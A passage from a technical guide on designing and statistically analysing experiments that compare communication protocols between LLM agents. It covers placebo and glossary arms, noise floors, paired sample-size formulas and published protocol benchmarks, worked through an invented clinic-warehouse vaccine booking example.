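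A comparison should control for tools as well as tokens. One of the positive results in the audit, 96.51% against 57.0%, came from a comparison with unequal tools. If a protocol includes a program that checks the booking, the plain arm should have it too, unless the program is what the tester wants to evaluate.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched the tokens that models could spend on reasoning. They gave a single agent the entire budget and divided the same budget among the members of a team. The questions required several linked facts. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent compared with debate, the most consistently strong team design, as follows:

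| Budget for reasoning (tokens) | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither system had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The budgets were upper limits, and the agents often used much less. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used about half as many reasoning tokens as a team working in sequence. Its lower token use does not undermine the conclusion, because a baseline that matches the team with fewer tokens can still rule out a gain.

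Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data-processing inequality, a theorem about information. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it. If *I* is the amount of information that one thing provides about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Rewriting a context as messages can lose information about the answer but never add any. An agent that has *C* could write the messages for itself, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than that of an agent with only *M*. Ao and colleagues make the same argument, which is limited because a model may not use everything in its context. When the researchers masked 70% of the context or replaced that much with random words, the team working in sequence did better than the single agent. When they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent usually still did better.

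The argument assumes that one agent can have the whole context, and in many handoffs none can. The clinic may be unable to show its contracts to the warehouse, and the warehouse may keep its records private. If the purchasing agent has *C*<sub>1</sub>, the booking agent has *C*<sub>2</sub>, and *M* is the message between them, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*<sub>2</sub>, *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>).

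The right-hand side of the inequality describes an agent with both contexts, which is still the best case in principle but isn't available. The real alternative to a good message is a booking agent with no message, which the left-hand side describes, so the same mathematics now favours communication. The inequality also can't rank two protocols. Both produce messages from *C*<sub>1</sub>, and unless one message could be derived from the other, either might preserve more of what the booking agent needs.

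### A better prompt or a different model

Agents receive a protocol as instructions, so adding one always changes the prompt. The new instructions may include definitions, worked examples or a general warning to be careful, any of which might help even if the agents exchanged no messages. The developer has also probably spent longer improving the new prompt than the old one.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that changed one instruction and kept the files and the rest of the prompt identical. Six models each worked on five scenarios, running each scenario 20 times with an instruction to use subagents and 20 times with an instruction to work alone, for 1,200 runs in all. The researchers confirmed that every run told to use subagents had started one and that no run told to work alone had. A protocol test needs the same check, because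 agents sometimes skip steps they were told to take.

Both arms had access to the same information, but the delegation arm read more of the files, so a tester should log which files the agents open.

The researchers set the instruction themselves because agents that choose to delegate may face different problems from agents that don't. Comparisons drawn from a team's ordinary logs have the same weakness. In CooperBench, pairs of coding agents that began with a plan had fewer merge conflicts, but those pairs may have had easier tasks or a better start.

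Trying many versions of a protocol's prompt can also give it a hidden advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 team designs, none of which was truly better than the baseline. Picking the best design without accounting for the search produced a false gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure. A developer should therefore tune the protocol on one set of tasks, test it on another, and spend similar effort tuning the plain version.

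Every arm should use the same models in the same roles, with the same settings. If a protocol adds a checking agent, that agent should not be a stronger model, because pairing a weak model with GPT-5 raised scores considerably in the divided puzzles even without a protocol. Providers can update a model during a test, so the tester should alternate between arms instead of finishing one before starting the next.

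### Six versions of one system

Suppose the clinic's protocol has three parts. Both agents get a glossary that lists the units, quantities and date formats each side uses. The booking agent then restates the order in the warehouse's terms. Finally, the purchasing agent compares the restatement with the contract and must confirm it before the booking goes ahead. The tester runs the same orders through six arms.

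1. **Plain messages.** The purchasing agent sends the order and the booking agent acts on it.
2. **Plain messages with the glossary.** Both prompts contain the protocol's glossary, word for word, but the agents exchange nothing extra.
3. **The full protocol.** The agents have the glossary, restate the order and wait for confirmation.
4. **The protocol with placebo messages.** The agents have the glossary and the original order still arrives, but messages of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the rules for parking at the loading dock, replace the restatement and the confirmation.
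5. **The protocol minus one component.** For example, the booking agent restates the order but does not wait for a confirmation. Each component needs its own version of this arm, as in the clause-by-clause test on the divided puzzles.
6. **A full-information baseline.** One agent has the contract, the email thread and the warehouse's records, and makes the booking itself.

The first four arms form a chain, so the total gain splits into three parts:

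*S*(protocol) − *S*(plain) = [*S*(glossary) − *S*(plain)] + [*S*(placebo) − *S*(glossary)] + [*S*(protocol) − *S*(placebo)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the definitions. The second is the effect of extra messages, whatever they contain, and the computation they cause. The third is the effect of what the agents told each other, which is the only part attributable specifically to the protocol.

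The glossary arm is a fair comparison only if someone could write the glossary in advance. If the protocol is meant for agents from companies that have never dealt with each other, the agents may have to discover the conventions during the exchange. In that case the full protocol starts without a glossary, so the placebo arm should too, and the glossary arm shows how well the agents could do if they already knew the conventions.

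As in the divided puzzles, the full-information baseline separates failures of communication from failures of reasoning. It also gives a rough upper limit on the team's performance, though a long combined context can make that limit too low. The baseline doesn't have to be a system the clinic could deploy.

If the protocol uses many more tokens than the placebo, the tester should add a version of the plain arm in which the booking agent reads the order several times and a program takes the majority reading. Voting may not help, because an agent that reads "8" as Fahrenheit once will probably do so every time. If voting does remove most of the failures, the agent was making random slips rather than repeating a fixed misunderstanding.

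### Matched and mismatched conventions

These arms show how much the protocol helps, but not whether it helps by resolving mismatched conventions. To find out, the tester runs every arm under two conditions. The clinic and the warehouse use the same units, quantities and date format in the matched condition, and different ones in the mismatched condition. The orders are otherwise the same.

Changing only the warehouse from Celsius to Fahrenheit would introduce a confound, since a model might be worse with Fahrenheit. The tester should therefore use all four pairings: both agents in Celsius, both in Fahrenheit, and each of the two mixed pairs. Each agent then uses each scale equally often in the matched and mismatched conditions. The glossary has to appear in the matched condition too, where it correctly lists the same scale for both agents. Otherwise, its presence would signal to the agents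 that something differs.

The quantity of interest is again a difference between two differences, as in Chu and Shen's lookup task:

*D* = [*S*(protocol, mismatched) − *S*(plain, mismatched)] − [*S*(protocol, matched) − *S*(plain, matched)].

If success means avoiding the failures that the team wants to prevent, the two brackets are the *b* and *a* of the break-even calculation, so one experiment supplies both. Here are some invented results, in correct bookings out of 100:

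| Arm | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Plain messages | 90 | 40 |
| Plain messages with the glossary | 90 | 70 |
| Protocol with placebo messages | 91 | 72 |
| Full protocol | 92 | 88 |
| Protocol without the confirmation | 91 | 74 |
| One agent with all the information | 94 | 93 |

The protocol adds 48 correct bookings when conventions differ and 2 when they match, so *D* is 46. But 30 of the 48 come from the glossary, a paragraph in a prompt that requires no extra messages. The placebo accounts for another 2 and the exchange for 16, most of which depend on the confirmation. A developer might reasonably adopt the glossary at once and then consider whether the 16 bookings from the exchange justify its overhead.

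A large *D* is not conclusive on its own, because a general improvement has more room to show itself where failures are common. Suppose a second look at each order halves every kind of failure. With the plain results above, matched bookings would rise from 90 to 95 and mismatched ones from 40 to 70. *D* would be 25 although the second look has nothing to do with conventions. Three checks help here:

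- Compare the share of failures removed. The second look removes half in both conditions, while the protocol in the table removes 80% of the mismatched failures and 20% of the matched ones.
- Calculate *D* again with the placebo arm in place of the plain arm. In the table it is still 15.
- Look at the wrong bookings themselves. A freezer held below 8 °F is clear evidence of a misread unit, whereas a booking for the wrong customer is not.

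Harder orders also help, because they leave more room for improvement in the matched condition.

The tester should vary whether the team is exposed to the failure that the protocol is supposed to prevent. For a protocol meant to stop omissions, the tester can keep conventions the same throughout and compare orders where the booking agent already knows that the vaccine must not freeze with orders where only the purchasing agent knows it.

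### Reading the pattern

Several combinations of results have a fairly clear interpretation, provided the differences are larger than chance would produce.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The protocol helps mainly when conventions differ, and the placebo does not help | The exchange corrects mismatches |
| The protocol and the placebo help equally in both conditions | The agents benefit from extra computation or a second look |
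| The protocol helps equally in both conditions, and the placebo does not help | The messages supply something other than conventions, such as a missing fact |
| The glossary alone does as well as the protocol | The agents needed the definitions and the exchange only adds overhead |
| The glossary does not help, but the protocol does | The agents ignore the definitions until something makes them apply them |
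| The protocol lowers success when conventions match | The protocol causes failures of its own |
| The full-information baseline also fails | The task is too hard for the model, or its instructions are unclear |

Removing one component at a time can mislead when two components do the same job. If a field called `max_temp_celsius` and a restatement would each catch the same mistake, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. The tester can detect this by also adding each component separately to the plain arm.

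The pattern also doesn't show whether the protocol improved the messages or made the receiver more careful. Replaying saved artifacts, as Sun and colleagues did with the missing approvals, can separate those two effects.

The full design has at least twelve combinations of arm and condition, and more if the protocol has several components to remove. A tester who can't run them all should keep the plain arm and the full protocol in both conditions, and add the glossary and the placebo only where conventions differ. Those six combinations are enough to calculate *D* and to split the gain on mismatched orders into its three parts. The tester can run the component tests later if the full protocol produces a gain.

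### When a placebo wins

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a placebo arm on a hidden-profile task with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All the agents saw four facts that favoured a decoy, but each saw only two of the six that favoured the right candidate. The placebo arm replaced each message an agent would have read from a partner with text from a different question, cut or repeated to match the message's character count.

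| Arm | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 30 separate attempts, each with part of the evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guess | 25.0% | none |
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |

If the vote had been the only baseline, a tester would have found a gain of 17 points at almost the same number of tokens, and would probably have attributed it to communication. The placebo shows that the agents did not need relevant messages to do that well. They rarely sent all the relevant facts, since every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6.0% of the questions.

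This doesn't show that the real messages were worse than silence, because the placebo also had an effect. The agents mostly favoured the decoy at the start. In exploratory logs, an agent whose four partners all named the decoy abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate, but 63.0% of the time when it read placebo messages instead. The irrelevant messages apparently led agents to abandon a shared mistake and choose almost at random, which was an improvement only because they had been doing worse than chance. The same four candidate names also appeared in every question, so a message about another question could still seem to recommend one of them. The placebo arm also used 48% more tokens than the debate, although the messages had the same number of characters.

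A placebo for the vaccine test should therefore contain no temperature, quantity or date, since any of these might mislead the booking agent or prompt it to reconsider. The placebo should have as many tokens as the protocol message it replaces, and the tester should measure how much the agents write in response. Another arm, in which the agents wait and receive no added message, would show whether the placebo itself changes their bookings.

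## Separating a real effect from noise

In the invented results for the clinic and the warehouse, the placebo messages added two correct bookings out of 100. Running the same arm again could have changed the number by more than that. The difference that chance alone produces between two runs of equivalent systems is called the noise floor. A protocol's gain is evidence that the protocol works only if it is larger than chance would normally produce.

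### Why identical runs differ

A model writes one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same request should always get the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server batches requests from many users, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Each user's reply therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the researchers sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, they got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first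 102 tokens, and then 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the server took 42 seconds with this change, up from 26.

Rounding changes the text only where two tokens have almost the same score. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, disturbed a small Qwen model's internal state as it generated text. The text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two tokens nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 where one token scored clearly higher. The model wrote for all five members of a committee, and three of the 15 altered texts that the researchers followed to the end of the discussion led to a different final decision. Because the researchers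 chose which texts to follow, 3 in 15 is not a general rate.

When an agent uses tools, a small change in its wording can lead to a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero that began with the same 93 tokens. The run that then wrote "Let me search" searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the run that wrote "Let me check" searched a whole directory and solved the task. The researchers also tested 12 setups ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

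The agents' environment varies too. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests a way of giving a coding agent feedback after a failed first attempt. The feedback can't affect the first attempt, so first attempts should have had the same results with and without it. Instead, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail in one pair of runs, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) in another. The logs show servers that had not finished starting, commands that timed out, and files listed in a different order. The paper attributes the variation to these causes and not to the model, but its runs used commercial model services, so rounding probably contributed as well.

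A protocol test would still be noisy if agents' replies were perfectly repeatable. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran five-agent committees on hardware where exact reruns gave identical transcripts. Rewording the scenario without changing its meaning still often changed the committee's decision, because each agent's message became part of what the next one read. A protocol always changes the wording, so even a useless instruction would turn some successes into failures and some failures into successes. It takes a large number of tasks to tell whether one kind of change outnumbers the other.

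### An 18-point gain that disappeared

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this noise in an experiment originally meant to compare two ways for agents to learn from each other's failed actions. The tasks were 100 customer-service conversations from the retail part of the benchmark τ²-bench, where a program checks the shop's database at the end of each conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, at temperature zero.

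In the first arm, agents shared nothing. In the second, the software put a summary of earlier failures at the start of the agent's prompt. In the third, it added a warning whenever the agent repeated a call that had come before an earlier failure. The team attempted each task twice. On the first attempt the store of failures was empty, so there was nothing to summarise or warn about, and all three arms should have done equally well. These are the gaps between their success rates, in points:

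| First attempts compared | First run | Second run | Both runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing minus warnings | 10 | 0 | 5 (−2 to 12) |
| Summary minus no sharing | 8 | −3 | 2.5 |
| Summary minus warnings | 18 | −3 | 7.5 (−1 to 15) |

The researchers call the two runs "seeds", but each was a fresh run of the same tasks, because the provider offers no way to fix the model's randomness. The top row is the cleanest comparison, because the researchers inspected the code and found that neither arm had any effect when the store was empty. The summary arm ran extra code but returned the prompt unchanged.

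The 18-point gap had a *p*-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. Someone who stopped after the first run could have reported a large, statistically significant benefit from summaries that did not exist. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy at first suspected that the summary code had a real effect, but withdrew the idea when the second run showed a gap of −3 points.

Most of the gaps in the table are no larger than chance would produce with 100 tasks. In the first run of the clean comparison, 32 tasks had different outcomes in the two arms. If each of them was equally likely to go either way, the gap has a standard error of √(0.32/100), or 5.7 points, and gaps of up to 11 points in either direction are unsurprising. The 18-point gap is harder to explain by chance, which would produce one that large only about once in 250 comparisons. It may still be chance, or something may have affected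 a whole run, such as a change at the provider.

The noise floor therefore depends on the number of tasks. The upper limits of 12 and 15 points come from 200 pairs of attempts, and 2,000 pairs would have given much lower limits. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy listed ten published gains from eight papers on multi-agent systems, seven of them below 12 points, but they present the list only as motivation. The papers used other models, tasks, measures and sample sizes, and a 6-point gain on several thousand tasks could be sound. The list is a good reason to distrust a gain under 12 points from a single run of 100 tasks, but it gives no reason to think the seven gains are false.

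The floor also comes from one small model on one benchmark, and it did not carry over to other settings. With the same model on airline tasks, the gaps were about zero. With the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the retail tasks, they ranged from 3.3 to 20 points, and the summary arm now started behind. Each of these checks had only 30 tasks, too few to establish the floor in either setting, because a gap of 10 points would be unremarkable at that size. The same limit applies to another check, in which the researchers repeated each arm on 30 tasks, found gaps of 0 to 3.3 points (at most one task), and concluded that the provider's randomness adds at most 3 points.

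### Scoring only the trials that could differ

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend scoring coordination only on trials where the mechanism could act. In their test, the store recorded only failures, so these trials were second attempts at tasks that both compared arms had failed the first time. On any other trial, at least one arm had nothing stored to share.

This left between 28 and 35 of the 100 tasks for each comparison. In most of those, both arms succeeded or both failed, so only 8 to 17 tasks per comparison could distinguish them. Summaries and warnings each won five tasks against the other. Against no sharing, summaries won two and lost six, and warnings won six and lost eleven. With eight such tasks, even a seven-to-one result would have given *p* = 0.07. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, calculates that about 30 such tasks are needed for a good chance of detecting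 a three-to-one split. The comparison therefore can't show whether sharing failures helps, harms or has no effect.

Scoring every task dilutes the effect of a protocol that can act on only some of them. Suppose a protocol can act on 30% of tasks and prevents 20 failures per 100 of those. Over all tasks, the effect is only 6 points. If outcomes differ between arms on 30% of tasks, both overall and among those the protocol can act on, a tester would need about 650 tasks to detect the 6-point effect. Detecting the 20-point effect takes about 51 tasks that the protocol can act on, which means running about 170 tasks and scoring only those 51. Companies that test website changes also limit their analysis to the users a change can affect. *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that if a change can affect only 5% of users, analysing those users alone cuts the variance about twentyfold.

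The tester has to pick the active trials by something the protocol can't influence. First-attempt failures qualify, because the store was still empty when they happened. If the clinic's tester scored only the runs in which the booking agent asked a question, the protocol arm would contribute many ordinary orders, because the protocol tells the agent to ask. The plain arm would contribute only the few orders confusing enough to prompt a question without that instruction. The tester can avoid this problem by planting the mismatches, which lets them know which orders are mismatched before any agent sees them and make as many as the test needs.

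### How many tasks a test needs

In a paired test, both arms attempt the same tasks, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the usual formula for unpaired tests required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

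Tasks with the same outcome in both arms give no information about which arm is better. The others are called discordant. Let *d* be the share of tasks that are discordant, and *e* the effect, which is the share that fail only under plain messages minus the share that fail only under the protocol. Score each task 1 if only the plain arm fails, −1 if only the protocol fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is *e* and the average squared score is *d*, so the variance is *d* − *e*². With *n* tasks, the 95% interval for the effect is approximately

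*e* ± 1.96 √((*d* − *e*²)/*n*).

To plan a test, the tester needs an effect large enough to stand out. It should be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5% level, and another 0.84 to give an 80% chance that the test will find it. The total is 2.8, and 2.8² is 7.84, so the number of paired tasks is about

*n* = 7.84(*d* − *e*²)/*e*².

For an effect of 5 points with 20% of tasks discordant, this gives 7.84 × 0.1975/0.0025, or about 620 tasks. Other combinations, rounded, are:

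| Effect to detect | *d* = 0.15 | *d* = 0.20 | *d* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 | 1,730 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 460 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 110 | 150 | 230 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that the 114 public retail tasks, run once in each arm, are just enough to detect a 15-point difference, and that a 5-point difference would need about 1,000 tasks.

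If the set of tasks is fixed, the formula can be rearranged to give the smallest effect the test is likely to find, which is about 2.8√(*d*/*n*). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to a comparison in which 35 of 200 questions were discordant and gets 8.3 points. A test that small could find nothing even if a 5-point effect exists.

Standard sample-size calculators can lead to too small a sample for a paired comparison. In Kotawala's example, comparing success rates of 65% and 60% required 1,028 paired tasks. Three common tools give a figure for unpaired samples, and a user who then applies the textbook adjustment for pairing gets 515, about half the correct number.

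The *p*-value for a paired test usually comes from McNemar's test, which calculates how likely the split among the discordant tasks would be if each were equally likely to go either way. Software offers several versions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version needs noticeably more tasks than the ordinary or "mid-*p*" versions to detect the same effect.

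All these formulas assume that task outcomes are independent. In the *WatchPoint* experiment, each project had up to 20 tasks in sequence, and a failure could end the sequence. In one project, seven tasks that passed in one run all failed in the other, probably because of a single early difference. Those seven tasks are closer to one observation than to seven. 200 vaccine orders written from ten templates also carry less information than 200 orders written independently. The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from groups, such as projects or templates, instead of single tasks.

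### More tasks or more runs

A tester can also run each task several times and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that this reduces from the noise that it doesn't. Prediction noise comes from getting a different answer to the same question. Data noise comes from having chosen these questions and not others. With *N* tasks and *K* runs of each in both arms, the variance of the measured effect is

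(data variance + prediction variance/*K*)/*N*.

Wang found that when two models attempted the same questions, prediction noise usually made up most of the noise, so averaging can help a lot. On a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing alone reduced that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

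However, rerunning tasks doesn't reduce the data noise. Suppose the variance of 0.20 in the 620-task example is 0.05 from the choice of tasks and 0.15 from reruns. With five runs per task, the total falls to 0.08, and about 250 tasks are enough, but they require 1,250 runs in each arm instead of 620. If new tasks take no effort to write, running each one once is always the better use of a fixed number of runs. Repeats are worthwhile when tasks are hard to write, as realistic orders with a known right answer usually are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that includes the number of answers per question.

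Bjarnason and colleagues provide a table of how many runs are needed to detect an improvement. At their typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in their benchmark, so an agent could be reliably 2 points better on those tasks and no better on another 500.

Repeating the whole comparison on another day can also expose problems that affect every task in a run at once. The interval around the 18-point gap, 6 to 26 points, was calculated from a single run, so it didn't account for differences between runs. The next run produced a gap of −3 points.

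### Running the plain system against itself

A tester can measure the noise by running the plain arm twice and comparing the two runs as if one were a new protocol. The true effect is zero, so if the 95% intervals from such comparisons repeatedly exclude zero, the formula is missing a source of noise, and the tester needs to find it before testing anything else. The comparison also shows how many tasks are discordant because of noise alone, which helps the tester estimate *d* when planning the main test.

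This null test catches false gains but not missed ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore describes a method that pairs such a test with known positive controls, changes that should certainly produce an effect. For the clinic, a suitable control would be a message with every unit written out. If the experiment can't detect that improvement, its failure to detect an effect from the protocol is very weak evidence that there is none.

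Under the same method, testers set equivalence bounds in advance to define how small an effect must be to count as none. A tester who wants to claim that a protocol does no harm when conventions match might set the bounds at 3 points either side of zero. The whole interval for the effect must then lie within those bounds, and a result that is merely "not significant" does not support the claim.

### Several comparisons at once

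If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons and no protocol has any effect, the chance that at least one will have a *p*-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons. The 18-point gap was one of three comparisons, so its uncorrected *p*-value of about 0.004 becomes about 0.012. Holm's method gives the same protection and is less strict with all but the smallest *p*-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's because it limits the expected share of findings that are false, not the chance of having any false findings.

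Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more tasks. With three comparisons under Bonferroni, the 7.84 in the sample-size formula becomes about 10.5, so the test needs about a third more tasks. A full set of ablations could easily involve ten comparisons, which would require even more. Naming one main comparison before the test and treating the others as suggestions for later work requires fewer tasks.

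### A complete test

The numbers in this example are invented. The clinic and the warehouse have never dealt with each other, so the protocol has no glossary, only the restatement (with units and date format) and the confirmation. The tester writes 200 separate orders and runs each under both matched and mismatched conventions. A program checks the bookings, so the tester has no judge error to correct. The tester decides beforehand that the main comparison will be between the protocol and plain messages on mismatched orders.

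| Conventions | Failures: plain | Failures: placebo | Failures: protocol | Failed only with plain messages | Failed only with the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 62 | 58 | 34 | 40 | 12 |
| Matched | 24 | not run | 22 | 10 | 8 |

**Mismatched orders.** The protocol prevented 40 failures and 12 new ones appeared, a net reduction of 28 in 200, so *e* is 0.14. In total, 52 orders were discordant, so *d* is 0.26. The standard error is √((0.26 − 0.0196)/200), or 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from 7 to 21 points. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.0001.

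The 12 new failures may come from variation between runs rather than from the protocol. Suppose the tester ran the plain arm a second time and got 60 failures, with 17 orders failing only in the first run and 15 only in the second. Rerunning the same system would then produce about 15 new failures without any change to it, so 12 new failures would not be good evidence that the protocol did harm.

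**Matched orders.** Here *e* is 2/200, or 1 point, and *d* is 18/200, or 0.09. The standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from −3 to 5. The protocol may help slightly, do nothing or do slight harm. Because the interval extends past the bound of 3 points either way, the tester can't claim that the protocol makes no difference.

The protocol's effect is 14 − 1 = 13 points larger when conventions differ than when they don't. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a standard error of √(3.5² + 2.1²), or 4.1 points, and a 95% interval of 5 to 21 points. But the same 200 orders appear in both conditions, so it is better to calculate the difference in effect for each order and take the standard error from those 200 values.

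The protocol removed 45% of the failures on mismatched orders and 8% of those on matched orders. A general improvement, such as more careful reading, might have removed 45% of each. That would have been about 11 of the 24 failures on matched orders, or 5.4 percentage points, which is just above the top of the interval for matched orders. The test therefore only narrowly rules out this explanation.

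The placebo reduced failures from 62 to 58, which accounts for 2 points of the 14-point reduction, or about a seventh. The other 12 points depend on what the agents told each other. The placebo's small effect is better evidence against a general improvement, because the placebo gave the agents the same number of extra messages. Its share of the reduction is only a rough figure. If 16 orders failed only with plain messages and 12 failed only with the placebo, the interval for the placebo's effect is −3 to 7 points, so it could account for none of the reduction or as much as half.

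The 14-point result is much stronger evidence than the 18-point gap was, but it comes from one run and could have the same weakness. The tester should run both arms again on another day before relying on it.

### From the effect to a decision

Suppose the protocol uses 1,500 extra tokens per order, and a failed booking costs as much to put right as 30,000 tokens. The protocol then has to prevent 1,500/30,000, or 5 failures in every 100 handoffs, to repay its overhead. It prevents 14 per 100 when conventions differ and 1 when they match, so the break-even share of mismatched handoffs is

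(0.05 − 0.01)/(0.14 − 0.01) = 31%.

The protocol uses 1,500 tokens per order. If half of the warehouse's real orders are mismatched, it prevents 7.5 failures per 100 orders and saves an average of 2,250 tokens per order. If a tenth are mismatched, it saves an average of 690 tokens per order, which is less than it uses.

The 31% is much less certain than the effect it comes from. For any share of mismatched orders, the tester can combine the two measured effects in that proportion, calculate an interval for the failures prevented, and check whether the whole interval is above or below 5 per 100. If the tester again treats the two conditions as independent, the whole interval is above 5 only when more than about 68% of orders are mismatched, and it is never entirely below 5. A test can therefore show that the protocol prevents failures without showing whether it prevents enough of them to be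 worth using.

A warehouse where four in five orders are mismatched could adopt the protocol on this evidence if the second run gives a similar result, but one where a quarter are mismatched would need a larger test. With 800 orders and the same proportions, the uncertain range would shrink to between about 17% and 45%, which still includes a quarter. Using fewer tokens for the restatement might then help more than testing more orders, because at 750 extra tokens the break-even share falls to about 12%.

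## What published protocol comparisons found

A published comparison of protocols is more useful if every arm had the same information and the same budget, the tasks contained some mismatch or missing fact for the protocol to fix, and the researchers knew how much their results vary by chance. Each of the seven comparisons below falls short on at least one of these four points.

### Four delivery standards

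*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared A2A with three other standards for messages between agents. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) works like an ordinary web service. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) adds verified identities and end-to-end encryption. Agora is a decentralised protocol whose agents refer to shared descriptions of routines. The model, prompts and division of work stayed the same, and only the software that carried the messages changed.

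| Protocol | Answer quality (1 to 5) | Tasks completed | Mean response time (seconds) | Encoding time per message (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 2.51 | 9.29 | 9.70 | 1.20 |
| ACP | 2.27 | 5.25 | 9.66 | 0.13 |
| ANP | 2.14 | 7.28 | 11.36 | 1.60 |
| Agora | 2.33 | 6.27 | 13.14 | 4.00 |

The quality and completion scores come from questions about documents, with an LLM judge scoring quality. The times come from a separate test in which a coordinator passed 1,000 questions to four workers.

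Teams completed 77% more tasks with A2A than with ACP, a surprisingly large effect for a standard that only delivers what the agents write. Du and colleagues suggest that A2A's light messages and Agent Cards suit a planner that assigns roles, but every protocol ran from the same plan, so easier planning can't explain much. More likely, some messages arrived late or not at all, leaving the next agent without its material. Messages had a 30-second limit, and each protocol's adapter (the software that connects it to the agents) may have handled delays differently. The paper's main text describes each protocol as keeping its own retries and reconnections, but an appendix states that the adapters had these switched off and a common layer handled recovery.

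The quality and completion scores also have no error bars, and they rank the protocols differently, with ANP second on completion and last on quality.

The researchers also built a router that picks a protocol for each job, and its results provide an accidental null test. When agents kept crashing, the router picked A2A, and the team recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 for A2A without the router. For the queue of questions, it picked ACP, and the mean response time was 168 milliseconds shorter than for ACP without the router, nearly five times the gap between ACP and A2A. The protocol was the same with and without the router, so these differences came from the router's own software or from chance.

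The slower responses with Agora are too consistent to be chance, but encoding messages accounts for only about 4 milliseconds of the 3.48-second gap between Agora and ACP. The rest could come from the protocol's design or from the one implementation the researchers tested. They had planned to compare several implementations and expected the order to hold. A check with two other models doesn't help, because its "end-to-end" times of 0.1 to 4.1 milliseconds are far too short for a model's reply and closely match the encoding times.

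The more useful result comes from the crash test, where teams using A2A found answers at 99% of their earlier rate after agents crashed and rejoined. Teams using Agora reached 81%. The paper treats this only as a sign that messages were getting through again, but that matters to anyone whose servers often fail.

### Two implementations of one standard

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of a Hop*, found that the choice of implementation can greatly affect how long a handoff between agents takes. They compared two software libraries for A2A, Python-A2A and A2A-SDK, with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), an Ecma International standard. One agent picked out relevant Reddit communities and handed off to another, which searched them. On one machine, the handoff took 7.9 milliseconds with NLIP, 32.2 with Python-A2A and 66.1 with A2A-SDK.

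Most of A2A-SDK's extra time came from opening a connection. When the researchers let it reuse connections, the difference shrank, and on their fastest machine A2A-SDK took 9.5 milliseconds and NLIP took 8.8. The two A2A libraries were also about equally fast on that machine. A tester who used only one library on one machine could easily have mistaken that library's connection handling for a property of A2A.

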